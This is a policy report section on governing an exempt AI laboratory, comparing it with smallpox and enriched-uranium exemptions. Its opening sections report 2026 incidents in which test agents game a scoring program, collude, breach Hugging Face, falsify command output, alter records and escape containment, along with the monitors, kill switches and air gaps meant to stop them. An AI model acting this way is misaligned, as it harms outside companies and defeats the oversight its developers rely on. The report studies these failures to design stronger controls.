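OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It used ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model of about the same scale as the company's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

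OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July, although they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack.

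The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Most agents had already found the answers by cheating, and they warned in their messages that the program might reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected login details for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customer data.

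Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, eight days after the main break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the agents' activity was.

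OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the agents were less prone to break into infrastructure, with the largest reduction more than 100-fold. The company estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. No independent party has confirmed these figures, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards.

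### Other breaches and the pauses that followed

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that a testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the three companies learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them. In August, Meta confirmed that a similar error had let its model Muse Spark break into another company.

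OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed several training runs. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports. The company paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release.

Another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

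The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop a model anywhere in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models stop answering until it works again. An exempt laboratory should copy this design so that an attacker or an escaping agent cannot keep a model running by disabling the off-switch. But an agent can do a lot in 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

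Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 30 November, it announced it had postponed the first phase of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

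An exempt laboratory could pause without losing customers to a rival, but hospitals would have no other supplier during the pause. The laboratory would need to keep an older, well-tested model running, unless that model had contributed to the problem.

### Engineering failure or loss of control

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blames the incidents on the companies' engineering. He says their sandboxes, the restricted environments in which they run untrusted programs, were leaky. Forlini (2026) interviewed him about the same events in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If LeCun is right, a purpose-built laboratory could avoid the problem by building better sandboxes.

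Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees that the company neglected basic practices that would have prevented the attack. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that talk of autonomous models conveniently relieves OpenAI of responsibility. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, similarly regards deceptive behaviour in a test as evidence about the developer's safety measures. She wants companies to face reporting duties and liability.

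There is good evidence that avoidable mistakes contributed to the failures. Anthropic's partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and OpenAI ran a hacking test without using monitors it already had. But better engineering may be harder than these mistakes suggest. OpenAI rebuilt part of the affected system by 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. They exploited previously unknown flaws, which ordinary maintenance cannot fix in advance. The September escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will take years, while models' abilities advance much faster than computer security.

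Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the events a "significant loss of control" in the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. This fairly describes the week before OpenAI noticed, though the company began stopping the runs on the day of its alarm. Some agents described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning and did not take part. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

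The two explanations are compatible. A weak sandbox gave the agents a way out, and their training had made them persistent enough to look for one. Even if LeCun's explanation is right, an exempt laboratory would have to assume that its models may try to leave, because nobody can judge a sandbox without testing it against an agent that is trying to get out.

A scientific laboratory would not need to run hacking tests, which removes one source of danger. However, OpenAI's agents had begun sending unauthorised messages during ordinary training runs in May. Impossible tasks were also a large part of the problem, and science has many of them. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack.

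A drug-discovery agent could be in a similar position if asked to find a molecule that blocks a certain protein when none exists. If its reward came from a program that scores molecules, it might tamper with the program instead of reporting failure. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. An exempt laboratory would need to do the same and accept "no suitable drug found" as a good answer.

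### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, a group of scientists published an open letter calling for stricter containment. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for AI research, did not sign. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and the list had grown to 499 by 19 October.

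The letter asks organisations that develop, test or deploy AI models capable of cyberattacks to adopt much stronger containment immediately and "initially default to air gapping" those models. It also asks governments and experts to set up an international body that would develop safe ways to give models more access, including internet connections. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* adds that the signatories want independent oversight because they consider voluntary commitments insufficient.

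The signatories accept part of LeCun's argument. In their letter, quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they call some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But they also want more research on making models behave predictably, and they warn in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* that future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

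Applied literally, the request would extend well beyond test laboratories and prevent OpenAI from selling GPT-6 Astra in its present form, because an air-gapped model cannot answer customers over the internet. However, the letter presents the air gap as a starting point and does not call for a compute cap or a single laboratory. Its recommendation also would not cover a narrow protein model that cannot attack computers, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

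The proposed register of failures would be especially useful for an exempt laboratory, whose directors might hide an escape to protect their exemption. Outside inspectors would need permanent access for the same reason. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by giving four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It did so voluntarily, though under political pressure and just after California had sued it over 80 alleged incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. An exempt laboratory should be required to admit inspectors, who should be able to stop a run.

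### A drug-discovery project behind an air gap

An air gap is difficult for scientists because they constantly rely on papers, databases, software, instrument readings and collaborators from outside their own building. OpenAI's test agents also needed outside software, so the company gave their supposedly isolated sandboxes access to an internal service that supplied it. That service was part of the system the agents misused in July.

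Suppose a university team wants a drug for Chagas, a parasitic disease. The team has found an enzyme the parasite needs to survive and asks an exempt laboratory for molecules that would block the enzyme. The laboratory's model runs on an isolated network, so people have to carry data in and out throughout the project.

| Stage | What people carry in | What people carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The enzyme's structure, earlier test results, recent papers and chemical suppliers' catalogues | Requests for missing data |
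| Design | Any database or program the site lacks | A list of 50 candidate molecules, after a check for dual use |
| Tests at the university | Measurements of how each molecule affected the enzyme and human cells | Suggestions for repeating doubtful tests |
| Redesign | The team's comments and new measurements | A revised list, after another check |
| Animal studies | Results on safety and dosage | Changes to the chosen molecule |

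How much the air gap slows the work depends on how long the other steps take. If staff need two working days to check and copy data each time it crosses the gap, and each round of design needs one crossing in each direction, the gap adds four working days per round. A round in which making and testing the molecules takes 20 working days would then take 24, a fifth longer. Ten rounds would take eight weeks longer, a modest delay for a drug that will take more than a decade to reach patients.

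If automated equipment tested the molecules in a day, the same four-day delay would make each round five times as long. An air gap would waste much of the speed that makes a very capable model valuable. It would also be unsuitable for urgent work, such as tracking a new virus whose genetic sequence changes weekly.

The laboratory could reduce the delays by keeping local copies of scientific databases and updating them through a one-way link, hardware that lets data in but not out. It could also install automated laboratory equipment inside the isolated site. This would get measurements to the model quickly, but the model would control the equipment and could make something dangerous before a person had reviewed the design. Staff would therefore need to approve each batch of chemicals or DNA separately.

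Bringing data out safely is harder. A chemist can read every entry in a list of 50 molecules, but reviewers may miss a fault or hidden function in a long computer program. If someone runs that program on a connected computer, the air gap offers little protection. An exempt laboratory would run this risk if it published scientific software, as Anthropic did with its protein-design programs.

A closed laboratory would need to check incoming files too. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. An outsider could also hide instructions for the model in a scientific paper or dataset.

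Isolated use is still possible. AI companies have agreed to make their models available on classified US government networks, including top-secret ones, according to Just Security. But an intelligence agency has its own data and staff inside the network, while a medical laboratory would depend on thousands of outside scientists. A sensible compromise would be to isolate the general model and let scientists use narrower tools on connected computers, provided those tools could not carry out cyberattacks.

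### Stolen weights and insiders

Somebody could copy a model's weights out of the laboratory even if the model never tried to escape. A 2024 RAND report on this danger defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
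| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

An exempt laboratory would need the fifth level, because under a cap its weights would be worth more than any company's are today.

RAND recommends physically limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, which would take almost four months to copy over a link that carries 100 kilobytes per second. The same link could carry more than 30 pages of text every second, so scientists could still ask questions and read the answers. This would be much more convenient than an air gap, but it would do little against an agent like those in July, because the commands for a cyberattack are also short. A limited link is therefore enough only if the laboratory is confident that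 its model will not attack anyone.

Companies say they now protect their weights better. According to UA.News, Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. OpenAI has further restricted access to its weights. Outsiders cannot tell how much safer this makes them, because a count of repaired flaws does not show how many remain. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises developers for being vague about which extra measures they apply to their riskiest internal models, and when. An exempt laboratory should commit to a specific level of security and let a government security agency test it.

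Insiders are a harder problem because the laboratory has to trust somebody. An air gap stops remote thieves, but the people who carry data across it could steal part of a model on the same portable drive that holds a hospital's measurements. No one person should be able to both approve and carry out a transfer. The laboratory could also bar outside scientists from the rooms with the weights, since they need only the model's answers. MAGIC's background checks and secrecy rules would help, but they wouldn't catch every spy. Klaus Fuchs had clearance to work at Los Alamos and passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

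The laboratory would need reliable records to catch a dishonest employee or a misbehaving agent. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts from July contained command results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the investigators saw were obvious tests of the technique, and agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents also tried to alter the original records, but the investigators found no case where this worked. An exempt laboratory should keep its records on separate computers, where neither the model nor the staff who run it can change them, and the outside inspectors should hold a copy.

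## Smallpox virus and enriched uranium: dangerous materials reserved for research and medicine

Governments have reserved other dangerous materials for science and medicine for decades. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep live smallpox virus for research, while all others have had to give it up. This exemption was due to end in 1993 but still has no end date. Governments have also let research reactors and makers of medical isotopes use highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb, though that exemption has shrunk a great deal.

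### Two laboratories for the smallpox virus

According to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026), smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped its spread. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

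The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, who caught it in 1978 while working on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Investigators never established for certain how it reached her from the laboratory. WHO was already asking laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and her death made it harder for them to refuse. By 1984 only the American and Soviet collections remained, which are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state research centre in Siberia.

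#### How WHO approves the research

The two laboratories must submit proposals for work with the virus to a WHO committee of outside experts, which the Assembly set up in 1999 and which can reject them. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that the committee assessed ten continuing projects in 2018 and that WHO's staff then approved them. All work with live virus needs WHO's permission in advance and must take place in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. A drug company with a promising compound therefore never receives the virus and has to work with Atlanta or VECTOR.

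WHO also prohibits genetic engineering of the virus and any attempt to make live virus from its DNA. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 percent of the viral genome. These rules are recommendations, which each government is supposed to write into its own law or biosafety guidelines.

The committee has not always favoured such tight limits. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reported that it once voted to let researchers add a fluorescent marker to the virus to speed up drug screening. The purpose was medical, and the experts who approved it knew the field well. But it would have been the first permitted genetic modification of the smallpox virus, and critics of any exemption fear that permitted uses will gradually widen in this way.

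#### Inspections

Since 2007, the Assembly has required WHO to inspect both sites every two years, according to WHO (2017). A team of international biosafety experts checks 16 areas of laboratory management, and WHO publishes the results. Successive teams have judged the stocks secure while recommending improvements.

WHO has not kept to the timetable. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the Covid pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In September 2019, a gas explosion started a fire in a VECTOR building under repair. Russian officials said the room contained no dangerous pathogens, but the list shows no inspection for another four years. Atlanta went three years without a visit over much of the same period.

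The system also depends on the goodwill of the countries it supervises. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, had warned that the United States needed to be a WHO member to inspect the Russian laboratory, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025).

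The CDC nevertheless admitted WHO's inspectors three months after the withdrawal. They found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan (WHO, 2026). That is reassuring about the Atlanta laboratory, but a future government could refuse to let inspectors in, and WHO has no power to compel it to admit them.

### Deadlines that kept moving

WHO first planned to destroy the smallpox virus stocks in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* attributes the delay to pressure from the United States and other developed nations, which wanted to continue research in case the disease returned. The World Health Assembly has revisited the question many times since.

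| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them temporarily, until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them longer for further research |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, on a date to be agreed |
| 2024 | Keep them, with another review by 2029 |

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) reports that in 1999 the World Health Assembly asked a group of experts to establish what research, if any, was still necessary before the world could agree on a date for destroying the virus. In 2002, the Assembly extended the period for keeping the virus, which was again supposed to be temporary (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2003). In 2011, it confirmed that it would destroy the virus once the crucial research allowed, but did not say which results would be enough.

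#### Real need or self-interest

Defenders of the stocks say the research is unfinished. Grant, in *Researchers*, describes how three scientists led by Inger Damon of the CDC appealed for a delay. Damon knew the subject as well as anybody, but her employer held one of the two collections.

In 2018, most members of the expert committee thought that nobody needed live virus to develop safer vaccines, except in studies already approved. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. Most wanted to keep the virus for work on antiviral drugs, especially a second drug that would attack the virus differently from the first.

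Critics think the programme has outlived its purpose. Asher cites a 2010 review commissioned by WHO, which concluded that the stocks served no essential purpose for public health. The People's Health Movement told WHO's executive board in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the approved research was growing when it should have been shrinking towards zero. The group repeated its call to destroy the stocks in 2024, and argued in *Smallpox eradication* that inspectors' regular recommendations show that the sites still carry some risk.

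Keeping the virus also does diplomatic harm. In *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, Gronvall and Sell accept that the American samples are secure but argue that keeping them helps Russia spread false stories about American biological weapons.

The committee had once been split, but by 2024 it had reached a consensus for keeping the virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the reasons as preparing for smallpox and fighting mpox, a related disease that spread worldwide in 2022. Mpox is a respectable reason for research, but it was not the reason for the original exemption. The case for keeping the virus has moved from smallpox vaccines to a first antiviral, then to a second antiviral and mpox.

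Each step was reasonable by itself and could have been taken in good faith. Scientists who work on a virus are the most likely to notice useful questions about it, so the exemption may never end if it lasts until they run out of questions.

Distrust between the two holders makes the problem worse. Talk With Rattan cites a US intelligence assessment that Russia probably secretly keeps some of the virus for military use. An American government that believes this will see little benefit in destroying its own declared stock, and Russia can reason the same way about the United States.

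### What the smallpox research has produced

The best evidence for the programme is tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved to treat smallpox. Researchers could test it against the live virus in the laboratory, but there were no patients to test it on, so US regulators relied on safety trials in healthy people and experiments on animals infected with related viruses. The exemption therefore helped to some extent, but much of the evidence for the drug did not require the smallpox virus.

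Russia approved another antiviral, NIOCH-14, in 2022. The two laboratories have also developed diagnostic tests and antibodies. The research programme for 2020–2023, set out in WHO slides, included testing 15 promising compounds against live virus.

The benefits for mpox have been mixed. According to WHO, member states in 2024 credited the research with helping the response to mpox. But Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* reports that tecovirimat was safe but did not speed recovery from mpox in a large international trial, and that a study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a similar result. WHO has also noted resistance to the drug in rare cases that needed long treatment. These findings do not prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox.

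Vaccines have probably helped more, but they are a weaker reason to keep the virus stocks. Smallpox vaccines contain vaccinia, a milder relative of the virus, so manufacturers can make them without handling the smallpox virus. Live smallpox virus is useful for testing whether antibodies from vaccinated people can neutralise it.

WHO controls smallpox experiments in Atlanta and Siberia but not who receives the resulting vaccines and drugs. *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (National Academies, 2024) reports that WHO's committee concluded countries did not share vaccines and drugs equitably during the 2022 mpox outbreak. It also reports that many countries would depend on American supplies to contain a smallpox outbreak.

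### Virus outside the two laboratories

In the summer of 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration researcher clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found a box of 16 old vials that were labelled as smallpox or might have contained it. Grens reports in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that Congress, the CDC and the FBI investigated. Tests found live virus in six of the vials, including a previously unrecorded strain. The CDC later destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

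These vials dated from the 1950s, so for roughly 30 years the world had believed the United States kept the virus in one place when it kept it in two. People had forgotten the vials rather than stolen or hidden them, and an inspector checking the freezers in Atlanta could not have found them.

A different problem appeared when Canadian scientists made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not cause the human disease, without starting from a natural sample. They reported the work to WHO's committee in 2016 and published it in January 2018. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that the idea of a virus confined to two laboratories "doesn't hold any water anymore" (*National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*). A group advising WHO had warned in 2015 that advances in biology were increasing the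 risk that smallpox would return.

The possibility of recreating the virus supports both sides of the debate over destroying the official stocks. If someone could recreate it, destroying the stocks would remove less of the danger, and the world would have more need of good drugs. But scientists who have the genome sequence can do much of their work without live virus. Destruction would also be less final, since they might be able to recreate the virus if they ever had an overwhelming reason to use it. Those who defend keeping the stocks have the stronger argument about preparedness, though it supports research on countermeasures more clearly than it supports keeping the virus permanently at two sites.

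### Highly enriched uranium in reactors and hospitals

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched (HEU), and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched (LEU), and a bomb made from it would be too large to be practical.

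Research reactors produce neutrons rather than electricity, and scientists use the neutrons to study materials and make radioactive isotopes. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) lets engineers build a small core that gives an intense beam. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied reactors and fuel to friendly countries. This helped science, but it left material that could be used in a bomb at universities with few guards.

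Producers of medical isotopes also used HEU to make molybdenum-99. A producer puts a small piece of uranium, called a target, into a reactor and extracts the molybdenum created when uranium atoms split. The molybdenum decays into technetium-99m, which doctors inject in tiny amounts to scan the heart, bones and other organs. Technetium-99m is the most widely used isotope in medical imaging and is used in tens of millions of scans a year.

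Hospitals cannot stockpile molybdenum-99 because half of any batch decays every 66 hours, leaving only about 17 percent after a week. When ageing reactors in Canada and the Netherlands were out of service at the same time in 2010, hospitals had to postpone scans or use other methods. Any attempt to take highly enriched uranium away from the producers therefore had to keep molybdenum-99 deliveries going.

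#### Replacing the material

In 1978, the US Department of Energy started a programme to convert research reactors to low-enriched uranium. A core needs 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235 at 19.75 percent enrichment as at 93 percent. To fit the extra uranium into elements of the same size, engineers developed denser fuels. Isotope producers needed new targets and new ways to process them, and had to prove to medical regulators that the product was still pure.

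In 1992, Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium to operators who agreed to convert to low-enriched uranium when a suitable fuel became available. It relaxed the rule in 2005 for producers in Canada and four European countries, after lobbying by the isotope industry. Medical need widened the exemption for uranium, much as it had for smallpox.

The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 reversed the direction of policy. It provided for a ban on exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for medical isotopes after seven years, which the government could postpone for up to six more if the supply of isotopes made without HEU was still too small. It also funded alternative ways to make molybdenum-99 in the United States. From 2013, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU, which gave them a reason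 to buy these doses before the ban took effect.

The government postponed the ban in 2020. In January 2022, the secretaries of energy and health certified that other sources could supply enough molybdenum-99 for American patients, and the ban took effect. South Africa and the Netherlands had already converted their production to LEU, which Australia had used from the start. Belgium's producer completed its conversion in 2023. Patients still get the same technetium.

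#### Where conversion has stalled

The reactors have been harder to convert. More than 100 research reactors and isotope plants have switched to LEU or closed since 1978, but in 2016 a National Academies committee counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used HEU or planned to, many of them in Russia. Several of the most powerful American ones, including those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Missouri, were waiting for a denser fuel still in development. The US government has repeatedly delayed their conversion, in some cases into the 2030s.

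Germany gave its FRM II reactor near Munich until 2010 to reduce the enrichment of its fuel, then extended the deadline to 2018, which the operators also missed. This looks a lot like the smallpox case. The scientists needed intense neutron beams and had no adequate substitute, so the deadline slipped.

New uses can also appear. In 2023, former officials and arms-control experts protested a planned American reactor experiment that would use more than 600 kilograms of HEU. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU as roughly enough for one bomb, so the experiment would use more than 20 times that amount.

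### Why one exemption shrank

The availability of a substitute explains much of the difference, since HEU disappeared from isotope production once LEU could replace it and remained in use in the reactors where LEU could not. But officials could also measure the need for medical isotopes by comparing the doses American hospitals required with the doses available. Nobody can measure the need for "crucial" smallpox research this way, so WHO's committee has to rely on judgement, and its members will naturally hesitate to end work that might save lives.

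Control over the supply also mattered. The isotope producers depended on the United States for HEU, so Congress could end the exemption by stopping the shipments. WHO can refuse an experiment with smallpox virus, but the laboratories in Atlanta and at VECTOR already have the virus, and WHO cannot take it away from the powerful American and Russian governments.

The uranium law also provided for the ban to take effect eventually and limited how long officials could postpone it. The Assembly set deadlines for destroying the smallpox stocks too, but the stocks stayed in the freezers whenever it agreed to another delay. An exempt AI laboratory would be like the smallpox sites, because it would hold the model itself and could keep using it while governments argued about the next extension.

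### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI chips with uranium because both are physical inputs that governments can track and withhold. The analogy works fairly well for chips, since a company needs many of them and cannot copy them. This report extends the analogy to trained models and adds the comparison between an exempt AI laboratory and the smallpox stocks. Trained models differ from both uranium and smallpox virus in important ways.

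| | Enriched uranium | Smallpox virus | Above-cap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an inventory reveal a theft? | Usually, if enough is missing for a bomb | Perhaps not, because a thief could grow more from a trace | No, because the original stays in place |
| How could others get it without theft? | By enriching uranium in a large plant | From forgotten samples or by synthesis | By training a similar model |
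| Can it act on its own? | No | It can spread, but cannot plan | Yes, if its operators run it as an agent |

An inspector can weigh uranium when it arrives, estimate how much the reactor consumes and measure what is left. Isotope production uses up only a few percent of the uranium-235 in a target, so the waste needs guarding too. The inspector's accounts are never perfect, but a bomb takes kilograms, and a loss that large should eventually show. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the original unchanged, so counting the laboratory's files would not reveal the copying, though network records might.

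Smallpox is a closer comparison than uranium because a tiny sample can become a large one and anyone can copy the genome sequence. Witnesses could certify that the six vials from Bethesda were destroyed, but not that they were the last. Forgotten copies of AI models are also likely, because developers save many intermediate versions during training and keep backups in case a computer fails. If a government ordered an exempt laboratory to delete a model, inspectors could watch the staff wipe the main copy and never learn about a forgotten one.

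Inspections every two years would also be far too infrequent for AI. A freezer of smallpox virus changes little between visits, but OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind in less than seven months. Unlike a stored virus, an AI agent can also look for a way out of containment. OpenAI's agents broke into another company within days during the July 2026 tests, so an AI laboratory needs people watching while the model runs.

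The hardest part of the uranium example to copy with AI is the safer substitute. Low-enriched uranium could replace highly enriched uranium because it kept the medical benefit with much less of the danger. A model below the cap that matches an older one above it would not be a safer substitute, because it would have the same dangerous abilities and be available without the supervision required above the cap.

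Narrow tools, such as programs that read scans, are a better equivalent to LEU. Officials could test whether such tools are enough, much as they counted doses of technetium. They could list the medical tasks that justified the exemption, compare the large model with the best narrow tools on each, and withdraw permission for any task the tools did as well.

That would suit a task like reading scans, where the answer is known and doctors can agree on an acceptable error rate. It would be much harder to apply to open-ended research. A scientist looking for the cause of a disease cannot say in advance how good the model must be, and a more capable one might always find something the others had missed. The exempt laboratory could keep asking for another few years, as the smallpox laboratories have done, and each request might be justified.
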